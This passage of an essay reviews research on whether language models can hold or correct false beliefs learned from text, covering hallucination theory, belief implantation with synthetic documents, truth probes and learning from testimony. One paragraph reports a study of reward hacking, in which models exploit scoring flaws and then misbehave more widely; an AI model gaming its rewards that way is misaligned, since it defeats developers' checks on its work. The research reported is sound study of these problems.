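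The disease began to appear in chatbots' answers within weeks, according to the report in *Nature* that OSnews summarises. Developers usually need much longer to collect text, train a model on it and release it, so the first answers probably came from live search. A chatbot that finds a fake study and summarises it has a false source in its context, but its weights may contain nothing about the disease. Later answers could have come from either search or training, because the training data of models trained after early 2024 may include the fake studies. An experimenter could tell the two apart by turning off search and asking again.

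*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the hoax also fooled three researchers in India, who cited the fake studies in a paper that the medical journal *Cureus* published and later retracted. Before the retraction, the paper gave the false claim a second source that looked independent of the first, and both search engines and training datasets could have picked up the paper.

Retracted papers raise the same problem without a hoax designed for chatbots. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine free AI tools five tasks on each of 15 retracted articles. The tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the retracted one, say whether its journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight articles. Three tools made for research,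 SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't complete all five correctly for any article. In eight of its 15 topic overviews, SciSpace included the retracted article without a warning.

Labenbacher and colleagues say they can't determine why the tools failed. They suggest that the tools may have retrieved incomplete records or reasoned badly about them, and they note that several of the research tools rely on databases that their makers don't update regularly. Those tools may have failed because of out-of-date databases rather than anything the model learned. Some answers were also too unstable to reflect a belief. When the researchers repeated each question, the rating of Consensus's answer changed about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for ChatGPT 4.

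*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each about a retracted article on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question came from. A model will not repeat an article's claims if the article wasn't in its training data and it can't find the article by search, so the counts partly measure how much of the literature each system can reach. DeepSeek's low count may therefore not reflect greater care. The counts also don't separate claims found by search from claims learned in training.

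*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of how to remove learned claims from models, gives a clearer example of errors from training. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently repeated a scientific claim without properly accounting for its later correction. This single case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Facts the text leaves out

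Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model would still give false answers even if its training text contained no falsehoods, extending an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their proof relates writing true statements to the easier problem of recognising them.

Suppose a test consists half of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of false statements chosen at random. Let V be the number of plausible true statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The model judges each statement by the probability it would give to writing it, and accepts the statement as true if that probability is above 1/E. If m is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

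2m = (share of true statements it rejects) + (share of false statements it accepts).

Each false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E. If it accepts k false statements, the probability that it writes one of them is more than k/E, which is the share of false statements it accepts. So the second term is at most the probability that the model writes a false statement it accepts.

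The first term depends on calibration. In the sense needed here, a calibrated model writes statements from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. If it rejects a fifth of the true statements it is tested on, about a fifth of what it writes must therefore come from below the threshold. Little of this can be true, because there are at most V true statements there and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/E. The rest is false. Adding the two terms gives

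error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If it were large, the model could lower its loss simply by scaling up or down the probabilities of everything above the threshold.

The result applies to birthdays, which follow no pattern. If the text never gives a person's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Suppose it accepts a fraction f of the dates. It then rejects the right date with probability 1 − f and accepts a randomly chosen wrong one with probability f. Half of the test dates are right and half are wrong, so the model's error rate is (1 − f)/2 + f/2 = 1/2, whatever f is. Doubling this rate, as the result does, gives 1, so a calibrated model that has to give a date for someone whose birthday it has never read will almost always be wrong.

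Nobody can count the birthdays that the text leaves out, but a method from Alan Turing can estimate how often a question will be about one of them. If we remove one birthday statement at random from the collection, the chance that no other statement gives the same person's birthday is the share of statements about people whose birthday appears only once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. A new question from the same distribution has about the same chance of being about someone whose birthday the model has never seen.

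For example, suppose the training text contains N = 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only one for the person concerned. The singleton rate, s, is 0.20. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With δ at zero, this comes to 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 0.20 in this case, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. The theorem gives a useful lower limit only when there is a lot of data. With ten thousand statements, the third term would be about 0.90 and the limit would be below zero.

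Those 20 million birthdays that appear only once matter because they indicate how many birthdays are missing altogether. A model may have memorised every one of them, so the result doesn't mean that models get facts wrong because they saw them only once. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions from the earlier version of the theorem. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate at some rate once the unseen share is large enough, and the second is that this rate is roughly the unseen share.

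Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. These answers are hallucinations, but the model doesn't have a false belief about his birthday, because it gave a different date each time.

So this source of error lends Silver's argument little support. The errors can arise even if nobody wrote a falsehood, and acting in an environment wouldn't help much, since no experiment will reveal a stranger's birthday. The model needs either a document that gives the date or training to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated to ordinary text, but finished systems don't have to be. Post-training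 could teach a model to answer "I don't know" more often, although grading that rewards guessing discourages this.

The theorem assumes error-free training text, so it gives a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues note that models can also copy errors from their training text ("garbage in, garbage out"), but they don't analyse this cause formally because the connection is obvious.

### Facts that have changed

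Some false answers were true when people wrote them down. Suppose a prime minister held office for nine years and lost an election two months before developers finished collecting their text. Most passages that name the prime minister will name the old one. If a question gives no date, the model will tend to output that name for the same reason that the flat-earthers' model outputs "flat". But the model may also learn from the last two months of passages that later texts name someone else.

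If an election took place after the developers finished collecting the training text, the text doesn't include the result. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the new prime minister's name, although it might realise that time had passed and that someone else might now hold the office. A model may also assume that no time has passed, and some models reject the current date when a user gives it.

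Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) collected some evidence on this in *Believe It or Not* while studying something else. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models, about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Before they altered the model, it declined to answer about half of their open-ended questions on these events. When it did answer, it often favoured a false version in which the event had not happened. They had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version was usually more plausible based on text from before the cutoff.

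The model's answers were therefore reasonable given its evidence, but false. A person who had no access to news during those months would have made the same mistakes. Newer text would correct these mistakes, and a search engine can supply it without the model running any experiment.

### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Nobody knows exactly which pretraining passages led a model to a particular answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a false claim and creating the training text themselves. In synthetic-document finetuning, a language model generates thousands of documents that all presuppose the claim, and the researchers train another model on them with the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

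Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then generated about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. The generated documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model was trained on about 20 million tokens supporting each claim.

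The claims differed in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others described plausible but false events from before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity falls off with the cube of distance instead of the square.

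The researchers then tested whether the models did more than repeat the claims. One model had been trained on text claiming that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks required the model to state the temperature, but believing the false figure should change its answer to each. The models often used the implanted claims in such tasks, except for the most blatantly false ones.

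Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would give up the claims when challenged. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had the models look for errors in passages that assumed the claims, and had another language model argue against the claims for four turns. Claims implanted with documents mostly survived these tests, and the models often tried to persuade the other model. On six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference.

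For comparison, the researchers put the claims in prompts designed to be as convincing as possible. The prompted models also used the claims in related tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. A standard truth probe was little help in predicting this, because it classed most of the prompted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, much as it did with claims implanted through documents. A third method, which directly edits particular associations in the weights, did badly on most tests.

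Training failed to instil a consistent belief only when the claim openly contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as an error when asked to criticise a passage. By the definition used here, it held no consistent belief about gravity. Slocum and colleagues could predict much of a claim's success from the probability that the model gave to the false answer before any training on the documents, which was a better predictor than the model's own rating of how plausible the claim was.

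This suggests that the text a model has already been trained on can protect it from a later falsehood, but the protection depends on the content of that text. For a model pretrained on flat-earthers' libraries, "the Earth is round" would count as a blatant falsehood, and further training on documents that support it might have just as little effect.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on true and false statements from 59 subjects and tested them on a 60th. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about conceivable earlier events. Even when the probes detected a falsehood, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents contained an unusual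 number of words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probes may have picked up on this.

*Believe It or Not* is the best evidence that text alone can give a model a stable false belief, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining often does so. Misconceptions on the web appear alongside corrections, whereas these models were trained on thousands of consecutive documents that agreed with one another. When the researchers used only 2,000 different documents for one blatantly false claim, and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same, the model expressed the belief 50 percent of the time, down from 80 percent.

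### Implanted answers and actual decisions

Experiments in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) suggest that implanted beliefs can also be shallow, affecting a model's answers to direct questions much more than its choices in a task that depends on the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false content and compared them with models trained on matched true content. At a training dose of 1,000, the models trained on false content chose the false answer to direct questions in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. In a game where the right move depended on knowing a capital city, the false training raised the share of moves that matched the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

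Correction was also uneven, since truthful material restored the right answers to the direct questions but not the decisions that depended on them. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped giving the inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. The posts' wording had this effect even when they kept the number at 24.

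This result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' results on smart ovens and bakery budgets. The variety of the training text may explain part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues found that models applied a claim to related tasks better after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description. The tasks also differ, since a model has room to spell out its assumptions when it estimates a bakery's budget but not when it chooses a card. I don't think the two studies settle how often a model that gives a false answer also holds the false belief, but they show that a model can give the false answer every time and rarely act on it.

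A belief also has to affect what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. To test whether a belief could prevent this wider misbehaviour, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, although they totalled about 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The documents made a claim about what counts as good behaviour, so the result may not carry over to beliefs about ordinary facts such as the shape of the Earth.

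Researchers have also tried to teach models to believe whatever their prompt presents as fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), they fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about many false facts, each of which began with a marked section stating the fact. A user could then put a new false fact in the same section of a prompt without retraining the model. On some tests the model held such facts nearly as well as if it had been trained on thousands of documents about them, but on others it fell short. The rate of belief was still rising as the researchers added facts to the training.

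### Beliefs that the training text does not state

All of these experiments used text that stated or assumed the false claim. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn a belief from how someone who held it would react to everyday events. They relied on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's account of depression, which traces many of a person's reactions to a few core beliefs about themselves.

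Wu and colleagues chose three negative beliefs, of being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their three positive opposites. For each belief, a language model wrote about 343 short reactions to events such as a late bus. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions. They then trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

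The trained models were tested on a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest average probability per token. The analysis covered only kinds of question left out of training, such as how the speaker explains an event or what they do about it. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average, which is the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief between 31 and 41 percent of the time.

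Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this shift. The shift was more than a general turn towards gloomy or cheerful replies, and it persisted when the researchers removed the test items that most resembled the training text. It was smaller when the same reactions were attributed to someone called Sam. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the shift was 22.0 points when the model learned the reactions as its own replies and 16.5 when it learned them as Sam's thoughts.

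The belief also affected how the models answered factual questions. Wu and colleagues compared models trained to react as if they were incapable with models trained to react as if they were capable. The two versions got about equally many questions right when they couldn't answer "I don't know". When that answer was allowed, the "incapable" version gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. It had learned to act as though it knew less than it did, even though its training examples contained no factual questions.

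Describing the belief in a prompt could produce most of these changes in behaviour, so most of them do not depend on changing the weights. But beliefs from training partly lasted when the models changed roles. The shift kept between 44 and 88 percent of its size when the models answered as an ordinary assistant or without any instructions.

"Belief" may still be too strong a word for what the models learned. Even after training, they chose a reply that expressed some other belief more than half the time. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how strongly Llama 3.1 8B favoured each reply in a neutral setting, only 6.1 points of its shift remained, and that remainder was no longer specific to the belief they had trained. The model had partly learned to prefer certain kinds of reply whatever the situation. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a model would give up its belief when shown contrary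 evidence, such as a list of the questions it had answered correctly.

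## Whether text contains enough to correct its own errors

A doctor who has never run a trial can learn from a journal that a drug failed one, because someone else gave the drug to patients and recorded what happened. Text contains many such reports, along with measurements, refutations and retractions, so a reader can benefit from other people's interaction with the world. Philosophers call this learning from testimony. It is the main objection to the second premise of Silver's argument, that text does not show which of its statements are false.

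Testimony can correct some errors, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The claim goes back to a fraudulent 1998 study by Andrew Wakefield, which its journal later retracted. Other researchers studied hundreds of thousands of children and found no link. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) asked 18 chatbots about the claim. All of them rejected it without any observations of their own, mostly by citing Wakefield's discredited study or the later ones. But Collins and Thorne point out that developers may have supplied the right answer during post-training, so the survey doesn't show that a base model would reach it from the text alone.

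### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are a useful human comparison because they must learn about colour from other people. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can draw causal inferences about colours. They have therefore learned how colours relate to one another, as well as separate facts such as the colour of bananas.

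Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people on what animals look like. The blind and sighted participants' answers were similar overall. One of the researchers said in *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (Medical Xpress, 2019) that blind people "infer animal appearance from linguistic communication". Lions are part of the culture that blind and sighted people share, even though few city dwellers need to know what one looks like.

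Blind and sighted participants did not agree on everything. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The groups also sorted animals by colour differently. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a reply to Kim and colleagues, questions whether sighted people's language helps blind people learn the typical colours of animals at all.

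Some colours are easier to work out than others. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. A learner who knows what a stop sign is for can infer that it has to be conspicuous, which is a clue to its colour, but nothing else about a mug indicates what colour it is. Language models have the same trouble with birthdays, which can't be inferred from other facts about a person.

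Blind people may also use what they learn from others less than sighted people use what they see. *Haptic Compensation* describes an older experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Fruit can be sorted in many ways, so this isn't a mistake, but beliefs are supposed to guide decisions, and the participants' beliefs about colour guided fewer of theirs.

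A more serious limit of the comparison is that blind people do not learn from text alone. They touch and hear things, and they can ask questions and find out when they have misunderstood. They might also understand colours through their other senses, like the blind man in John Locke's writings who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites some evidence against that possibility. In a brain-imaging experiment, the similarity of colours showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people but in language-related regions in blind people. Altogether, the research suggests that people can have mostly true beliefs about things they have never perceived, but it doesn't show that they could have acquired those beliefs without interacting with anything.

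### When errors cancel out

Testimony is only useful if a reader can separate good reports from bad ones. The simplest method is to go with the majority. Suppose eleven writers report which of two ports is further north, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that at least six of them are right is

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k writers out of eleven. The majority is therefore right about 75 percent of the time, even though no single writer does better than 60 percent. With 101 such writers, it would be right about 98 percent of the time.

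If all eleven reports are copies of one original, however, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, because the copies are right or wrong together. The same is true if only six writers copy the same source and the other five look for themselves, because the six always form a majority. Counting documents on the internet can mislead in the same way, since many of them repeat one another.

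Majority voting increases error when most writers are wrong. If each of eleven writers is right with probability 0.4, because a common misconception misleads most people, the majority is right only about 25 percent of the time. Adding more writers would lower that percentage further.

Pretraining doesn't make a model take a vote in the first place. If 60 percent of comparable reports name the northern port correctly, the model learns to give that port a probability of 0.6, and if it picks its words at random it will be wrong 40 percent of the time, like a typical writer. To get the majority's answer, its users have to lower the temperature, a setting that makes likely words likelier. At temperature τ, the probability pᵢ of each word becomes

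pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.1, the probability of the correct port rises from 0.6 to about 0.98.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect in chess. They proved that a model which exactly matches the average of several experts can't outperform the best of them, provided each expert is equally likely to answer each question. Lowering the temperature removes this limit in two cases. A single expert may know the right answer but make random mistakes, or several experts may each know a different subject and guess about the rest. In both cases the right answer is the most common one, and the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

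They then trained models of 50 million parameters on records of games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below a certain level. The models had no board, no list of rules and no information about the players' strength, and they played no games during training. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

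The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players make less varied mistakes. They found that moves in common positions were less diverse in this model's training games than in the weaker players' games. They argue that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. The stronger players share weaknesses, which averaging can't remove.

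This is older work on small models, and chess is an unusually favourable case. Every game record ends with a result, and the records come from players who constantly tested their ideas and suffered the consequences of their blunders. Zhang and colleagues add that their models only removed errors and showed no new abstract reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". Using simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the training data help a model outperform its sources.

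### Recognising reliable sources

A reader who can tell which writers are reliable doesn't have to side with the majority. If one astronomer in the flat-earthers' library predicts every eclipse correctly and a hundred pamphleteers get them wrong, it makes sense to trust the astronomer on other matters too. Training a model to predict text creates some incentive to make such distinctions, because identifying the kind of author who wrote a passage helps predict the rest.

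In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful writers tend to share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model represents these writers as one "persona". They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, by training it further on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. On the remaining 164 questions, an automated judge rated 39 percent of Alpaca's answers truthful before this training and 74 percent afterwards. Human raters put the figures at 32 and 58 percent.

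The questions in the two sets were unrelated, so an answer about blood types could not have taught the model anything about the climate. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned from its pretraining text how a truthful author would answer, and that the extra training only made it answer like one. If so, the model had learned some truths that its earlier answers did not reflect. But they admit that it may have learned a shortcut, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

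To see where such a persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations written by several imaginary authors. They invented operators and gave each a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning might be addition and the false one subtraction, so that 3 op 2 is either 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. If an author had used the true meanings of three operators, the model trained on this version predicted that the author would also use the true meaning of a fourth, even though that author had never used it in the training data.

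In the other version, every author was truthful about some operators and untruthful about others, so no group of authors was consistently truthful. The training text still contained the true answer for every operator, but the model no longer reliably generalized an author's truthfulness to a new operator. To do so, it needed a pattern connecting the true statements as well as the statements themselves.

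Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Nothing in the equations marked the truthful authors as right, so a model would have learned the same two groups if the labels had been swapped. It could learn from its training text that there were two groups, but not which group was right. In the Alpaca experiment, people supplied that information by choosing the truthful answers.

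Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a model can learn this kind of distinction even when style gives nothing away. Their training passages each contained two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In 99 percent of the passages both facts were correct, and in the rest a random answer replaced each of them. A model that notices that the first fact is wrong can stop expecting the second to be right. If a share ρ of the passages is true, this saves up to

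H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of loss on the second fact. The saving is a full bit when half the passages are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

This was enough to produce an internal signal for truth. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, but a probe could separate true passages from false ones only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the effect in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model. When a question about which language someone speaks came after two false sentences instead of two true ones, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable. This suggests that the model had learned to predict further falsehoods after false text.

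Their evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, events that annotators had labelled "certain-false" appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels normally mark events that an article says did not happen, such as a strike that a union called off, and an accurate article can contain many of them. In the experiments, the "true" answer was also just the one that the training data usually gave. A model trained the same way on the flat-earthers' books would classify "the Earth is round" as false.

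A model might also learn to absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them, along with statements identifying the person behind each alias. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Identifications after the first string always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, while those after the second never did. For example, a statement beginning with the first string might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and other documents would then describe xyz as a queen.

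In a second stage of training, the model read statements from both sources about new aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. It then answered questions about an alias better when the previously reliable source had identified it. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second, although no one had told it to trust either one.

The difference was small, and the data were artificial. The experimenters also could not explain one result that doesn't fit this account. When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on statements from a completely new source than on those from the reliable one. The model may also trust a reliable source too much. When the first source was right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on that source's false statements more than on the other source's true ones, even though its training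 data contained answers that contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones.

"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the text. This is good enough if the rest is mostly right, or if it includes things that people have checked. The flat-earthers' astronomer would look reliable on eclipses because other people recorded when they happened. An astronomer who wrote only about the shape of the Earth would look unreliable, because every other book would contradict him.

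### Consistency and truth

True statements also have the advantage that they all describe the same world, so they cannot contradict one another. This can allow a model to store them in less space. A model that gives a text the probability p could encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so training that lowers the loss also makes the text more compressible. Suppose the flat-earthers' merchants record the distances between all pairs of 100 ports. There are 4,950 distances, but a model that places the ports on a globe can calculate them all from 200 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each port. If the merchants had made the distances up, the model would have to memorise each one.

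But some falsehoods are consistent too. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on collections of 5,000 mathematical problems, with each problem appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one collection, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

Measuring a preference for the correct answer turned out to be difficult. Researchers usually compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. But suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training text, and the wrong half is spread evenly over five possible errors. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.1, so the correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead added up all the errors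 that could have occurred:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50 percent on this measure, however many kinds of error there are.

When the errors were random, the largest original model (86 million parameters) gave the correct answers a share of 59 percent. The usual comparison, in which the correct answer beat the wrong one in 87 percent of pairs, would have suggested a much stronger preference. Smaller models showed no preference on this collection. When the errors followed a single false rule, no model favoured the correct answers, whose share ranged from 44 to 49 percent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the false answers being slightly shorter, so it is not evidence that the models preferred them.

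The same thing happened in ordinary prose. When Krestnikov changed names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models preferred the original paragraph in slightly under half of the comparisons. The models also favoured false answers when these were more common, choosing them in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed a false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did.

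Further experiments used models with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters. With random errors, the correct answers kept a share of 55 to 57 percent. When a digit in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn to predict it, the share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. The correct answer was still more probable than the error the rule produced, so these models hadn't switched to the false system. Their preference for the correct one may just have weakened.

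Krestnikov's results limit what compression can explain. Krestnikov first claimed that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is, but withdrew this claim in the current version of the paper. One test used false rules that relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If complicated falsehoods were at a disadvantage, the correct share should have risen with the size of the table, but it was 56, 52, 53 and 51 percent, respectively. This counts against the hope that a model will drop a false theory just because the theory needs many special exceptions.

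A false theory about the real world usually faces a harder test, though. In these collections, nothing outside the wrong solutions had to agree with the false rule, whereas the theory that the Earth is flat has to agree with sailing times, eclipses and the stars that people see in different countries. The need to agree with other facts may explain why the rule with a table of just one number did somewhat worse against the correct answers, even though it was perfectly consistent. It altered only the first multiplication in each solution, so the false arithmetic may have conflicted with the correct arithmetic in the other steps. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, and all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

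### Errors that no text contradicts

A falsehood is hardest to correct from text alone when everyone believes it, it fits everything else they write, and nobody has recorded an observation that contradicts it. A majority vote among sources then favours it, the sources that repeat it look reliable, and it compresses as well as the truth would. The second premise of Silver's argument is correct for such errors.

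Text can probably correct a false belief about the shape of the Earth, because the shape affects so many things that people write down for other reasons. A harder case is a useless remedy for an illness that always passes within a week. If everyone who falls ill takes the remedy, every case in the medical books will describe a patient who took it and recovered. A doctor could read thousands of these honest reports without finding any sign of a mistake, since somebody would have to leave a few patients untreated to reveal it. Many historical errors lie between these two cases. For instance, astronomers who thought that the Sun went round the Earth left careful planetary records, which later astronomers used to argue against that view.

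The defence of text therefore depends on texts disagreeing, but Brette argues in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* that language models can't handle disagreement. Each book added to a collection would add to a single store of knowledge only if the books agreed. Scientific theories replace and contradict one another, and any working field contains rival interpretations, so even a library of only textbooks would be inconsistent. A statistical model of that library will assert one thing or its opposite depending on the prompt, and will sound confident both times, because combining two confident statements produces "a confident contradiction, not doubt". In Brette's view, neither more text nor a larger model can solve this.

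This is a fair description of a model that only reproduces frequencies, but contradictions can still help a model improve. In the chess experiment, the weak players' mistakes cancelled out because the players disagreed. Krestnikov's models also did slightly better than copying frequencies when the errors were random. But neither experiment tested the case Brette has in mind, in which rival theories each have followers and a consistent body of evidence. Scientists often can't settle such a dispute by reading either. They look for an observation on which the theories differ, and existing text won't contain that observation if no one has made it yet.

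Collins and Thorne raise a different objection, that much of what scientists know is written down late or never. Collins, a sociologist, spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. For a 2014 study, he sent some of them a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They would not, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the style and subject reminded them of other papers by opponents of relativity.

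Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn which work to ignore mainly by talking to colleagues, and that language models have no access to those conversations. But some of the clues leave traces in print. A model could learn from citations that hardly any physicists cite a particular journal, and Collins and Thorne accept that it might reach similar judgements this way. They worry that a purely statistical test would also dismiss every radical new idea, because a correct idea has few supporters when it first appears. The physicists knew that they, too, might be ignoring "an unknown Einstein".

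Text can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. In April 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a large research effort to find the causes of autism, which would explore vaccines among other factors. Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking their panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, to see whether a wave of new publications changes the answers. If the answers changed, they would have depended on the number of documents rather than the quality of the studies.

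The knowledge missing from text can also be practical. In the early days of the TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser, many scientists tried to build one from published circuit diagrams. The natural place for the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, was on the bench, but this made the wire to the upper electrode too long for the laser to work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and people who spent time with them copied the arrangement, often without knowing why it mattered. The explanation, that a long wire has too much inductance for such fast pulses, became widely known and appeared in print only later.

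A language model trained before then would have had the same diagrams as the scientists who failed, and it might well have believed that the diagrams were sufficient. Once the explanation was in print, a later model could have learned it by reading, so this kind of gap mostly affects recent discoveries and not old, widely shared misconceptions. The scientists who failed had also done what Silver recommends. They built the laser, switched it on and saw that it didn't work, but many of them learned what to change from people who already had a working one.

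## Models trained only on historical text

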